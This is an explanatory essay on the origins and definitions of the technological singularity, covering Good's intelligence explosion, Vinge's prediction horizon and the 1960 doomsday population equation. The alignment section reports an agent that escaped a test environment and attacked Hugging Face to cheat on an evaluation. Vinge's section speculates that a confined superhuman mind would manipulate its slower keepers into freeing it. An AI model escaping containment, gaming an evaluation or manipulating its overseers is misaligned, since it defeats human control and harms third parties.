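# The Singularity as the Rapid Solution of Most Practical Problems: Origins, Definitions and Arguments

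## What the claim says and the terms it needs

The singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people, or technology that advances far faster than it does today, would transform human life. Writers since the 1950s have used the word for several different ideas. One is the claim that within years or decades of this change, people would be free of most of the troubles they have always lived with, including disease, ageing, poverty and scarce energy.

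The word "singularity" long belonged to science fiction and futurist writing, but it now appears in the business press. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now competes with it, wrote much the same. Neither remark is a promise that diseases will be cured. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which they could do for years while many people remained ill.

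### The promise in three parts

In its problem-solving sense, "singularity" means a short period in which people and machines solve most practical problems. The idea combines claims about scope (most practical problems), duration (years or a few decades) and cause (greater-than-human intelligence, or faster technology). Any one of these claims can turn out false while the other two hold.

A practical problem is a harm or a shortage in the world, such as a disease. This excludes open questions in mathematics, where AI has lately done very well. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A correct proof is enough to settle such a question for good, but ending tuberculosis means stopping people from catching it, which takes factories, clinics and patients who finish their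 pills as well as a good drug. The claim also covers "most" practical problems rather than all of them, so it could still come true if a few stubborn diseases remained, but not if AI cured cancer and did not reduce hunger or energy shortages.

The claim differs from ordinary optimism in how quickly the progress would happen. Many people expect medicine and engineering to remove many harms over the next three centuries. In the problem-solving sense, a singularity would bring that progress within part of one lifetime. There is no sharp cut-off, so it is unclear whether a transformation that took eighty years would count.

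Whether solving these problems would count as a singularity depends on the cause. If governments ended extreme poverty by redistributing existing wealth, without new technology, that would not be evidence for a singularity. Writers disagree about whether superhuman minds or a general acceleration of technology would solve the problems, so different evidence would count for or against their claims.

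### Superintelligence, self-improvement and alignment

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it is good at only one thing. The British mathematician I. J. Good used the older phrase "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, when he argued that such a machine could design still better machines.

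Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including its own successors. It can happen to different degrees. In the full version, as Axios defines it, AI can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Axios judged in August 2026 that the industry had not reached this point, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. But parts of the process were already under way, and investors were funding more of it. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to launch Discovery Loop, a startup that planned to apply its automated research system to its own AI designs first.

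"Intelligence explosion" is Good's term for the rapid rise in machine intelligence that recursive self-improvement might cause. Self-improvement can continue without causing one. If a system's first round of work on itself adds 10 points to some measure of ability, the second adds 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the total gain never reaches 20, however many rounds follow. An explosion requires the gains to stay as large, or grow, as the easy improvements run out.

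Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend it to have. It went wrong on a small scale in July 2026, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still trying to complete a task that people had assigned. They departed from what people intended only in their method. The problem-solving sense of the singularity assumes alignment, because a superintelligence with other aims might be able to end disease but never do so.

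### Arrival date and duration

The arrival date is when the singularity is expected to begin. For example, Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word popular, predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045.

Duration is how long the change takes once it has begun. Axios gives the example of an intelligence explosion that could finish quickly inside the laboratories but take far longer to alter daily life, because companies must redesign their work, governments must build up expertise and employees must decide when to trust the new systems. Each of these may be a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the others become. If a superintelligence appeared in 2030 and designed a cure for Alzheimer's disease in an afternoon, but trials and manufacture then took twelve years, the arrival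 would be early and the duration, for that disease, would be long. If it instead appeared in 2090 and the disease was cured by 2093, the arrival would be late and the duration short.

People who follow AI use "short timelines" both for the arrival of very capable AI and for the solutions it might bring. A forecaster with short timelines usually expects very capable AI soon, but a listener can easily mistake this for a forecast of cures soon. The same distinction matters when reading Altman, who puts the arrival in the present, while his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" describes a transformation that unfolds gradually as each new ability becomes routine.

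### What a singularity is in mathematics and in physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has one at zero. As x shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the result climbs from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and at zero there is no result. A sharp corner on a curve is also a singularity, but futurists borrowed the infinite kind. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* uses the mathematical term for cases where the growth rate of a quantity goes to infinity.

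Most fast growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. Growth is exponential when a quantity increases in proportion to its own size, as with a bank account that pays 1 per cent a year. In symbols, dN/dt = rN, where N is the quantity, t is time and r is a fixed rate. The doubling time is constant, about 70 years at 1 per cent, whatever the balance. One dollar left in that account for 2,000 years would become roughly 440 million dollars, and the balance would still be finite in any later year.

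Hyperbolic growth is different because the rate itself rises with the quantity. In the simplest case the percentage growth rate is proportional to N, so that dN/dt = N²/C for some constant C. The solution is

N(t) = C / (T − t)

where T is a fixed date. As t approaches T the denominator approaches zero and N grows past every limit. Each doubling uses up half of the time that is left. With 64 years to go, the quantity doubles in 32 years, again in 16, again in 8, and infinitely many doublings fit in before the 64 years are over. Mathematicians call T a finite-time singularity, a date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value. An exponential curve has no such date, however steep it looks on a chart.

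The word also has a meaning in physics. A black hole is a region of spacetime from which nothing, not even light, can escape, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) it typically contains a singularity at its centre. Singularities are usually defined in terms of paths that end, so that an object following one runs out of spacetime after a finite interval. In many cases the curvature of spacetime grows without bound along the path. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, does not describe anything beyond the path's end.

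Futurists took the idea of a limit to knowledge from the black hole. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman minds to the centre of a black hole, meaning that present-day people cannot see past it. Such a limit is a prediction horizon, beyond which people cannot forecast because minds greater than theirs shape events. The comparison conflates two parts of a black hole. The event horizon is the outer boundary, which hides the interior from anyone outside, whereas the singularity is the centre, where the theory breaks down. Axios was referring to the boundary when it wrote that AI's architects believe the singularity's event horizon "is already behind us".

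### The population that should have become infinite in 2026

The famous date predicted for a finite-time singularity has just passed. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They looked for a curve to fit 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958.

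Their reasoning began with animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle breed more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming nature and might grow faster. That assumption makes the growth rate rise with the population, which is the recipe for hyperbolic growth. The best fit was

N(t) = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

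with t in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is very nearly the simple formula above. The date of 2026.87 falls on 13 November, as *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* points out. The precision was not serious. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit carried an error of five and a half years either way.

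For November 1960, 66 years before the date, the formula divides 179 billion by 66 to the power 0.99, or about 63.3, which gives 2.83 billion people. The actual figure was roughly 3 billion, by Gibbs' account. The curve fits the distant past less well. For the year 1 it gives about 95 million people, while Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the population of 2,000 years ago at approximately 300 million. How well the curve fits antiquity depends a good deal on which population estimates are used.

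The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, and IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) gives 8.3 billion for the year.

| Date | Formula | Estimate | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 95 million | about 300 million | *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* |
| November 1960 | 2.8 billion | roughly 3 billion | Gibbs |
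| Start of 2023 | 47 billion | about 8 billion | U.S. Census Bureau |
| 1 July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.2 billion | U.S. Census Bureau |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | a little over 8 billion | U.S. Census Bureau |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation gave relatively accurate figures through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. The cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-up papers includes one in *Science* from 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The failure took time to show because the population at first grew faster than the formula implied. In 1962 the formula implied growth of 1.5 per cent a year, while the real rate, according to *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, was at its peak of about 2.1 per cent. The real rate then declined, while the rate implied by the formula rose to 2.9 per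 cent by 1993 and 10 per cent by 2017. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

Von Foerster may not have been much surprised. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with him, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha says it was meant to show that projecting a fixed rule forward is hopeless when the people it describes can change their behaviour, and to urge them to limit population growth before scarcity did. The paper itself proposed reducing the average family to a little over two children.

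If a formula reaches infinity at some date, it must have stopped describing the world by then. The 1960 equation stopped decades earlier, and it gave no way to predict whether the population would crash, level off or grow more slowly. Estimates of the date also vary. Johansen and Sornette, using both population and economic data, moved the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted it as a transition to qualitatively new behaviour, and thought that real-world limits would smooth out the transition and that it might already have begun.

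Physicists mostly treat their own infinities the same way. Newton's law gives an infinite gravitational potential at the location of a point mass, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nobody takes this for a fact about the physical world. In most sciences, such a result is a sign that the theory does not apply there. General relativity is the disputed case, because some physicists and philosophers accept its singularities as real features of the universe. No comparable theory supports a growth curve for technology. If a hyperbola fitted to computing power became infinite in 2045, the fit would show at most that the trend had to break by then. The break could bring cured diseases, stagnation or catastrophe, and deciding which to expect would require an argument about what more intelligent machines could do.

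## Machines that would do all further inventing: von Neumann and Good

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, appears to have been the first person to speak of a singularity in the history of technology. The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it made to people's lives, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

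Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not say which of the two men chose the word. Just before using it, he quotes von Neumann directly, worrying that people might one day stop valuing abstract science and turn their minds to "entirely different things". Ulam mentions neither intelligent machines nor the end of any disease or shortage. Either plenty or ruin could stop human affairs from continuing as before, and von Neumann's forecasts were sometimes gloomy. According to Ulam, von Neumann thought after the Second World War that another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but he was wrong. Vernor Vinge, whose own definition depends on superhuman minds, noted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

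"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, which both men would have known. Near zero, the function 1/x grows in size without limit. The function e^(1/x), which has an essential singularity at zero, behaves less regularly. It is about 22,000 at x = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at x = −0.1, and if x can be a complex number, the function takes almost every possible value infinitely often, however close x stays to zero. In this technical sense, the remark would mean that almost anything might happen near the singularity. But "essential" is an ordinary word too, and Ulam may have meant only that the change would be fundamental.

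### From one clever machine to an explosion

The idea that machines would take over the work of solving problems is much clearer in the writings of I. J. Good. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was the main statistician under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and in 1958 and 1959 he evaluated the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, for IBM. Turing had already said in a 1951 lecture, quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. In the quoted passage, he discusses who would be in charge but not what the machines would solve.

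Good set out his best-known argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of this long paper is a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning, and the argument takes up a single paragraph. Good first defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he continued, such a machine could design even better machines.

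Good did not explain why the new machines would be better than the machine that designed them. One possible reason is that people would have built the first ultraintelligent machine, and a far better designer than they are should be able to improve on their best effort. This argument could fail if their best effort was already close to the limit of what any machine can do. It could also fail because Good compared the machine with any one person, whereas a large organisation would probably have built it. A machine that outdid each of ten thousand engineers might not outdo all of them working together, at least until it had many copies of itself to work with.

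Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling near the human level. In a note, he considered whether people are not much cleverer than they are because very large brains are hard to organise, but he preferred physical explanations. Nerve cells may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a much larger head would make its owner top-heavy. Machines are not limited by head size, which is a reason to think they could pass human ability, though it leaves open how far.

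Good also dealt with an objection from a science fiction story, in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

The next step was the intelligence explosion, which Good said would "unquestionably" follow. Here he assumed what he needed to prove. One improved machine is not an explosion. Suppose that the first round of improvement adds an amount g to the machine's intelligence, and that each later round adds k times as much as the round before. The total gain is then

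g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

If k is less than 1, as in the earlier example where each gain was half the last, the total never exceeds g/(1 − k). If k is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount. If k is 1.1, the gains from fifty rounds add up to more than a thousand times the first gain. Good gave no reason to think that k would be 1 or more.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this as the central open question. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares it to a nuclear pile, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In his scenario for a low k, engineers build machines as able as von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, millions of such machines achieve little more than one, and life goes on mostly as before for centuries. His argument for a high k comes from evolution. Our ancestors' brains did not need ten times as long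 for each new advance in ability, and people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky calls his short version of this argument incredibly oversimplified. The argument makes a high k more believable, but it cannot settle the matter because natural selection and engineering are too different.

Good's 1965 argument also doesn't specify how long each round of improvement would take. If every round needed a new generation of chip factories and took five years, the fifty rounds in the example would last 250 years. In an earlier lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good had given a reason to expect a sudden change. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size. There would then be only a short interval between having no very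 good machine and having a great many excellent ones. Good wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the interval and give people a chance to adapt. His premise about critical size has not held up well, since programs far less capable than a person have been useful for decades.

### The last invention and its condition

If the explosion did happen, the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". People could still invent things for pleasure, as they still play chess, but they would have no practical need to.

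Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain how to make a machine docile, and the condition is close to circular. People would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be docile before they had any means of making sure that it was. His IBM lecture had the same gap. In the published version, he wrote that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which people now call alignment, but he did not explain how to do it.

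Many later writers leave out the condition that ends the sentence, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Even Yudkowsky omits it, although a footnote in the same paper makes the related point that whether a very powerful AI is good or bad depends on its goals. Without the condition, the sentence reads as a promise, but Good was describing only what would follow if people solved a problem that he had not solved.

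### What the machines were supposed to solve

Machines could take over all inventing and still leave practical problems such as malaria unsolved. In a brief comment in his 1965 paper, Good wrote that the machines would create social problems but might be able to solve them, along with the problems created by "microbes and men". That covers disease and much of the harm people do to one another, but Good said only that the machines might solve these problems, and he did not explain how.

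Good had made a bolder prediction in the earlier IBM lecture, where he expected people to hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines, after which nobody would need to work. He added that the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

Good's 1962 essay comes closest to the problem-solving sense of the singularity. He began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Once engineers could build that, he thought, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then undergo an "explosive" development, by which Good meant one far faster than any before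 it. The machines would tackle the hardest scientific problems, and fields such as medicine would make "giant strides every month".

The change this passage describes is wide in scope, short in duration and caused by machine intelligence. It includes the end of disease, though Good mentions that only in passing, as a cause of overpopulation. Efficient robots would also put people out of work. The machines would need to make useful political and economic suggestions to make up for the problems their existence had caused. Good hoped people would find the suggestions sensible, and joked that the machines should come in impressive, status-acquiring boxes.

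Good offered much less support for these solutions than for the machines themselves. He went straight from rapid progress in medical science to a world without disease, without discussing how treatments would be tested, made or delivered to patients. Even if an ultraintelligent machine improved itself as Good described, it might not be able to shorten those stages, so his forecast about disease could still be wrong.

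In a note at the end of the essay, the editor raised a different doubt. Some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had worked for decades without a decisive result. The example is poor, because the lack of progress may only mean that there is nothing to find. But the general point is fair, since a machine can far surpass every human scientist and still make slow progress on some problems.

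### Price, value and date

Good took the cost of his machine seriously because he had heard people dismiss intelligent machines on economic grounds. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that, if such a machine could be built, an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the cost. Bowden had overlooked this possibility because he treated human intelligence as the upper limit. Good gave no calculation to support his estimate that the cost would only double.

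Good based his estimate of the machine's worth on the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world C. F. Carter had put at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or 100 quadrillion pounds. He was half joking, and he said that the sign was uncertain, so the machine might do harm on that scale instead. Simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron, but he doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", about 280 million dollars at the exchange rate of the time.

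Good wrote that the machine was worth far more than Keynes "by definition", but this does not follow. His definition is about intellectual activities, and Keynes was valuable largely because governments acted on his ideas. A machine with better ideas that nobody used would be worth very little.

Good presented his dates as guesses. In his December 1958 lecture, he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to the end of 1988. In the 1962 essay he named 1978. By 1965 he was more cautious, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was more accurate about the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned through positive and negative reinforcement and handled ordinary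 language with ease. This is a fair description of today's language models, except that he suggested connecting the artificial neurons by miniature radio. The missed dates count against his forecasts of when such a machine would arrive, but not against his argument about what it would do, because that argument doesn't depend on the date.

### Survival, then extinction

The 1965 paper opens with a claim stronger than anything in the argument that follows: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Later, Good wrote only that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and he mentioned the opposite possibility, that people would become redundant. He did not say what people needed saving from, but Barrat thinks he had in mind the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Even if those dangers were as grave as Good believed,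 his claim also required that nothing short of ultraintelligence could deal with them, and he did not try to show this.

Good grew more concerned about the machine's dangers. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He stressed both its promise and its dangers, and proposed that someone should start an association to deal with the dangers.

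By 1998 Good had reversed his opening claim. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award that year, and he wrote a short third-person biography of himself for the occasion. His former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes from it. Good recalled that he had written of "survival" during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that the right word was "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

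Barrat is the only source for this text, and the society's published profile does not include the remark. He was also writing a book about the dangers of AI, and the remark supported his argument. Still, he quotes the document at length and says exactly how he got it, so it is reasonable to accept the quotation as genuine.

Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but in the quoted passage Good still expected machines powerful enough to take over. He had, however, given up hope that people would keep them under control, and he blamed rivalry between countries. In 1962 he had thought that the same rivalry might end happily. If America and Russia each built a machine, he wrote, the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge.

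## The singularity as a limit to prediction: Vinge

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, traced his idea of the singularity to a story he could not write. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that scientists have raised to human intelligence. The obvious sequel would follow the first human to receive the same treatment. Vinge tried something similar, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, quotes this recollection from *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge's 1987 collection. An author can invent a character richer or braver than himself, but he can't write down the thoughts of a far cleverer character without thinking of them himself.

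Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview quoted in Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. In January 1983 he published the idea in a column for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as "impenetrable" as the centre of a black hole. His subject was how much of the future people could understand, and he thought this limit ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

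The 1987 collection describes the singularity slightly differently, as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Nobody can know anything about an impenetrable future, but if only extrapolation fails, people might still learn something by reasoning in another way. Vinge never quite chose between these two versions of the prediction horizon, and whether anyone can promise cures from beyond it depends on which version is right.

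### Four routes and a date range

Vinge gave his fullest account at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent, or large computer networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

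Vinge called the improvement of people through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it was probably a much easier route than AI, because in humans evolution had already solved the hardest problems. The number of routes also made him more confident that one of them would succeed. But the routes are not independent, which weakens this argument. He said the first three depended on better computer hardware, and later added that the biological route did too, indirectly, so a long stall in hardware would have slowed all four.

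Vinge based his dates on the same hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's range depended on how much computing power a brain has, which experts disagreed about widely. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles in power every two years, closing the smaller gap takes ten doublings, or 20 years, so machines would match the brain in 2012. Closing the larger gap takes about 33 doublings, or 66 years, which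 moves the date to 2058. Most participants expected parity in ten to forty years, which is close to Vinge's own range.

Vinge explained why progress would then speed up by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation is tested in the real world. People can imagine what would happen and discard most bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A superhuman mind would simulate outcomes faster still. Developments that people expected in "a million years", if ever, would therefore probably come in the next century.

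The comparison is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it leaves out one advantage of natural selection, which tests in the real world and so cannot get a wrong answer from a bad model. If a mind's model of the body is wrong, simulating a drug a million times faster than a chemist can imagine it only leads to the wrong conclusion sooner. Vinge also did not say in this passage which million-year developments he had in mind, so his claim about speed is not yet a claim about disease or poverty.

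### Plenty without a singularity

For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Without it, technical progress would produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If engineers could not automate the design of better hardware, he expected progress to level off in the early 2000s. He thought people would probably regard this world without a singularity as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

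The singularity could also happen without solving anything for people alive today. Vinge thought the era after it could be "pretty bad" and listed human extinction among the possibilities. He was more frightened by the possibility that the new minds might still find minds of roughly human ability useful, and build them into larger systems as components. These minds might be the nearest thing to human beings left, and some might have a single-minded dedication that people today would treat as mental illness.

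Vinge did not think people could prevent this by locking the machines up. He asked his audience to imagine being confined at home by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also did not trust built-in rules, because a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less able than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machine. This second argument assumes that making a machine safe always makes it much less able, which Vinge asserted without evidence.

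Vinge's hopeful passages come closer to the problem-solving sense of the singularity. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times a person's capabilities, who could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. The world would be full of "benevolent gods". But Vinge called this a dream, and had just explained why he did not think rules could achieve it. Later in the essay, he wrote that if people could shape the singularity as they liked, immortality would be achievable. But a mind that stayed the same size would start repeating itself after a few thousand years. To live indefinitely, it would have to grow until it had little in common with the person who had wanted to live. Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to fit into "the classical frame of good and evil".

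Solved problems are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a singularity as Vinge defined it. In all his versions, greater minds take over and present-day people can no longer foresee events. In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of the essay, Vinge (1993) described writers of technically careful science fiction as the first to feel this "opaque wall across the future".

### Are posthumans understandable?

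Other people soon questioned whether the singularity really made the future beyond it unpredictable. The economist Robin Hanson wanted a more critical discussion than the subject usually got, so he invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The debate then moved for two weeks in September 1998 to the email list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Much of it concerned how fast growth could become, but the programmer Hal Finney asked in one message whether posthumans (the superhuman successors of human beings) would be understandable at all.

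Finney's message, in a selection from the Extropians email list (1998), responds to a popular argument that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects, and that people can therefore understand nothing about posthumans, just as insects understand nothing about people. Finney replied that insects probably do not understand anything, so their failure to understand people proves little. He thought a fair comparison should consider whether the model of the world built into an insect's instincts works when the insect meets people. Often it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and this is a successful prediction because some people try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney concluded that people might likewise foresee some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour, without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

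This is a good answer to the claim that nothing at all is predictable, but it doesn't help much with predicting cures. A butterfly's instinct to flee works because its ancestors lived among large animals for millions of years, whereas people have no such history with posthumans. The instinct also covers only what large animals have usually done, not insecticide or a farmer ploughing up the meadow. And the butterfly has no way to predict that some people would set up nature reserves for butterflies. The insects in Finney's example can predict danger at close range, but promising to end disease means predicting large and deliberate help.

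Michael Lorrey thought instead that the singularity would always be in the future. He saw it as a horizon that would recede as people approached it, because they would become more intelligent on the way and so see further. He argued that some people alive in 1998 already found the internet incomprehensible, while its users found it ordinary.

Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon, but he still preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. He also objected that a traveller who moves towards a horizon remains the same traveller. A child develops from an embryo of four cells, yet it would be odd to say that the embryo has merely improved its view. Lorrey's answer has another weakness for anyone making forecasts now, because even if enhanced people in 2050 can foresee events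 in 2060, that does not help an unenhanced person in 1998 to foresee them.

Damien Sullivan suggested that the superhuman minds were already here. He wrote that no one fully understands a Boeing 747, so the companies that build such things are already more capable than any of their members. He also considered a future in which people dissolved into a pool of shared thinking abilities. That would count as a singularity in the basic sense, because a novelist could no longer imagine stories about it, even if national income rose only modestly.

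Under this questioning, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this did not specify what the posthuman world would be like. Hanson was disappointed, and said that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. The reduced claim is less striking than the impenetrable black hole of 1983, but it is much easier to believe, because something can be less understandable than before without being unknowable.

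Vinge also agreed, in a reply to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, that his version of the singularity did not imply that anything would become infinite. He repeated the point in his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005). So the failure of von Foerster's population formula is not evidence against Vinge's version.

### Predicting the result without the moves

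Chess shows that people can know something about a mind that outthinks them. Nobody could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, would move next, because anyone who could would have been able to play as well by making the same moves. Yet its programmers knew that it would try to win, and a weaker player could be confident of losing to it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes how greater confidence in a program's strength makes people surer of the final outcome but less sure of the program's next move.

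The confidence about the outcome does not come from any forecast of the moves. Arbital shows this by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program that picks its moves at random. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a player, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. The player would make the same forecast for the random program, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random program. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strong idea that the player has missed, while one from the random program is probably a blunder.

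A promise to cure malaria could work in the same way. In 2026 nobody can describe the vaccine, drug or altered mosquito that a superintelligence would choose, but this alone does not make the promise unreasonable, because people can already define success as nobody catching malaria any more. The mathematical problems that OpenAI's Astra model solved in 2026 were similar. Mathematicians had stated them long before and could recognise a solution without being able to foresee it.

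The promise depends on several conditions that were already met in the chess example. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the aim of winning, whereas Vinge doubted that people could make a superhuman mind keep the aims they gave it. People could also judge Deep Blue's strength from its past games, but no superintelligence has a record against disease. A chess game also starts from a fair position. A grandmaster who begins without a queen may lose to a good amateur, and a problem in the world may be just as unfavourable if the solution needs resources that do not exist or cooperation that people refuse. Anyone who promises cures has to argue for each of these conditions, as well as for the machine's intelligence.

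Vinge partly accepted such promises. In his 1998 replies, he recalled suggesting that after the singularity people might be able to attain any goal they could state clearly enough to measure success objectively, though he accepted that some clear goals would still be impossible. Ending malaria fits his description well, unlike making people wiser. But an attainable goal may never be attained if the minds able to reach it are busy with something else.

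Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human mind that runs much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight, and evidently thought not. People can reason about what a weakly superhuman researcher would do, because it would do what human researchers do, only sooner. They can therefore forecast faster medical research by such minds without having to predict anything beyond the prediction horizon. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, while he thought the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the singularity.

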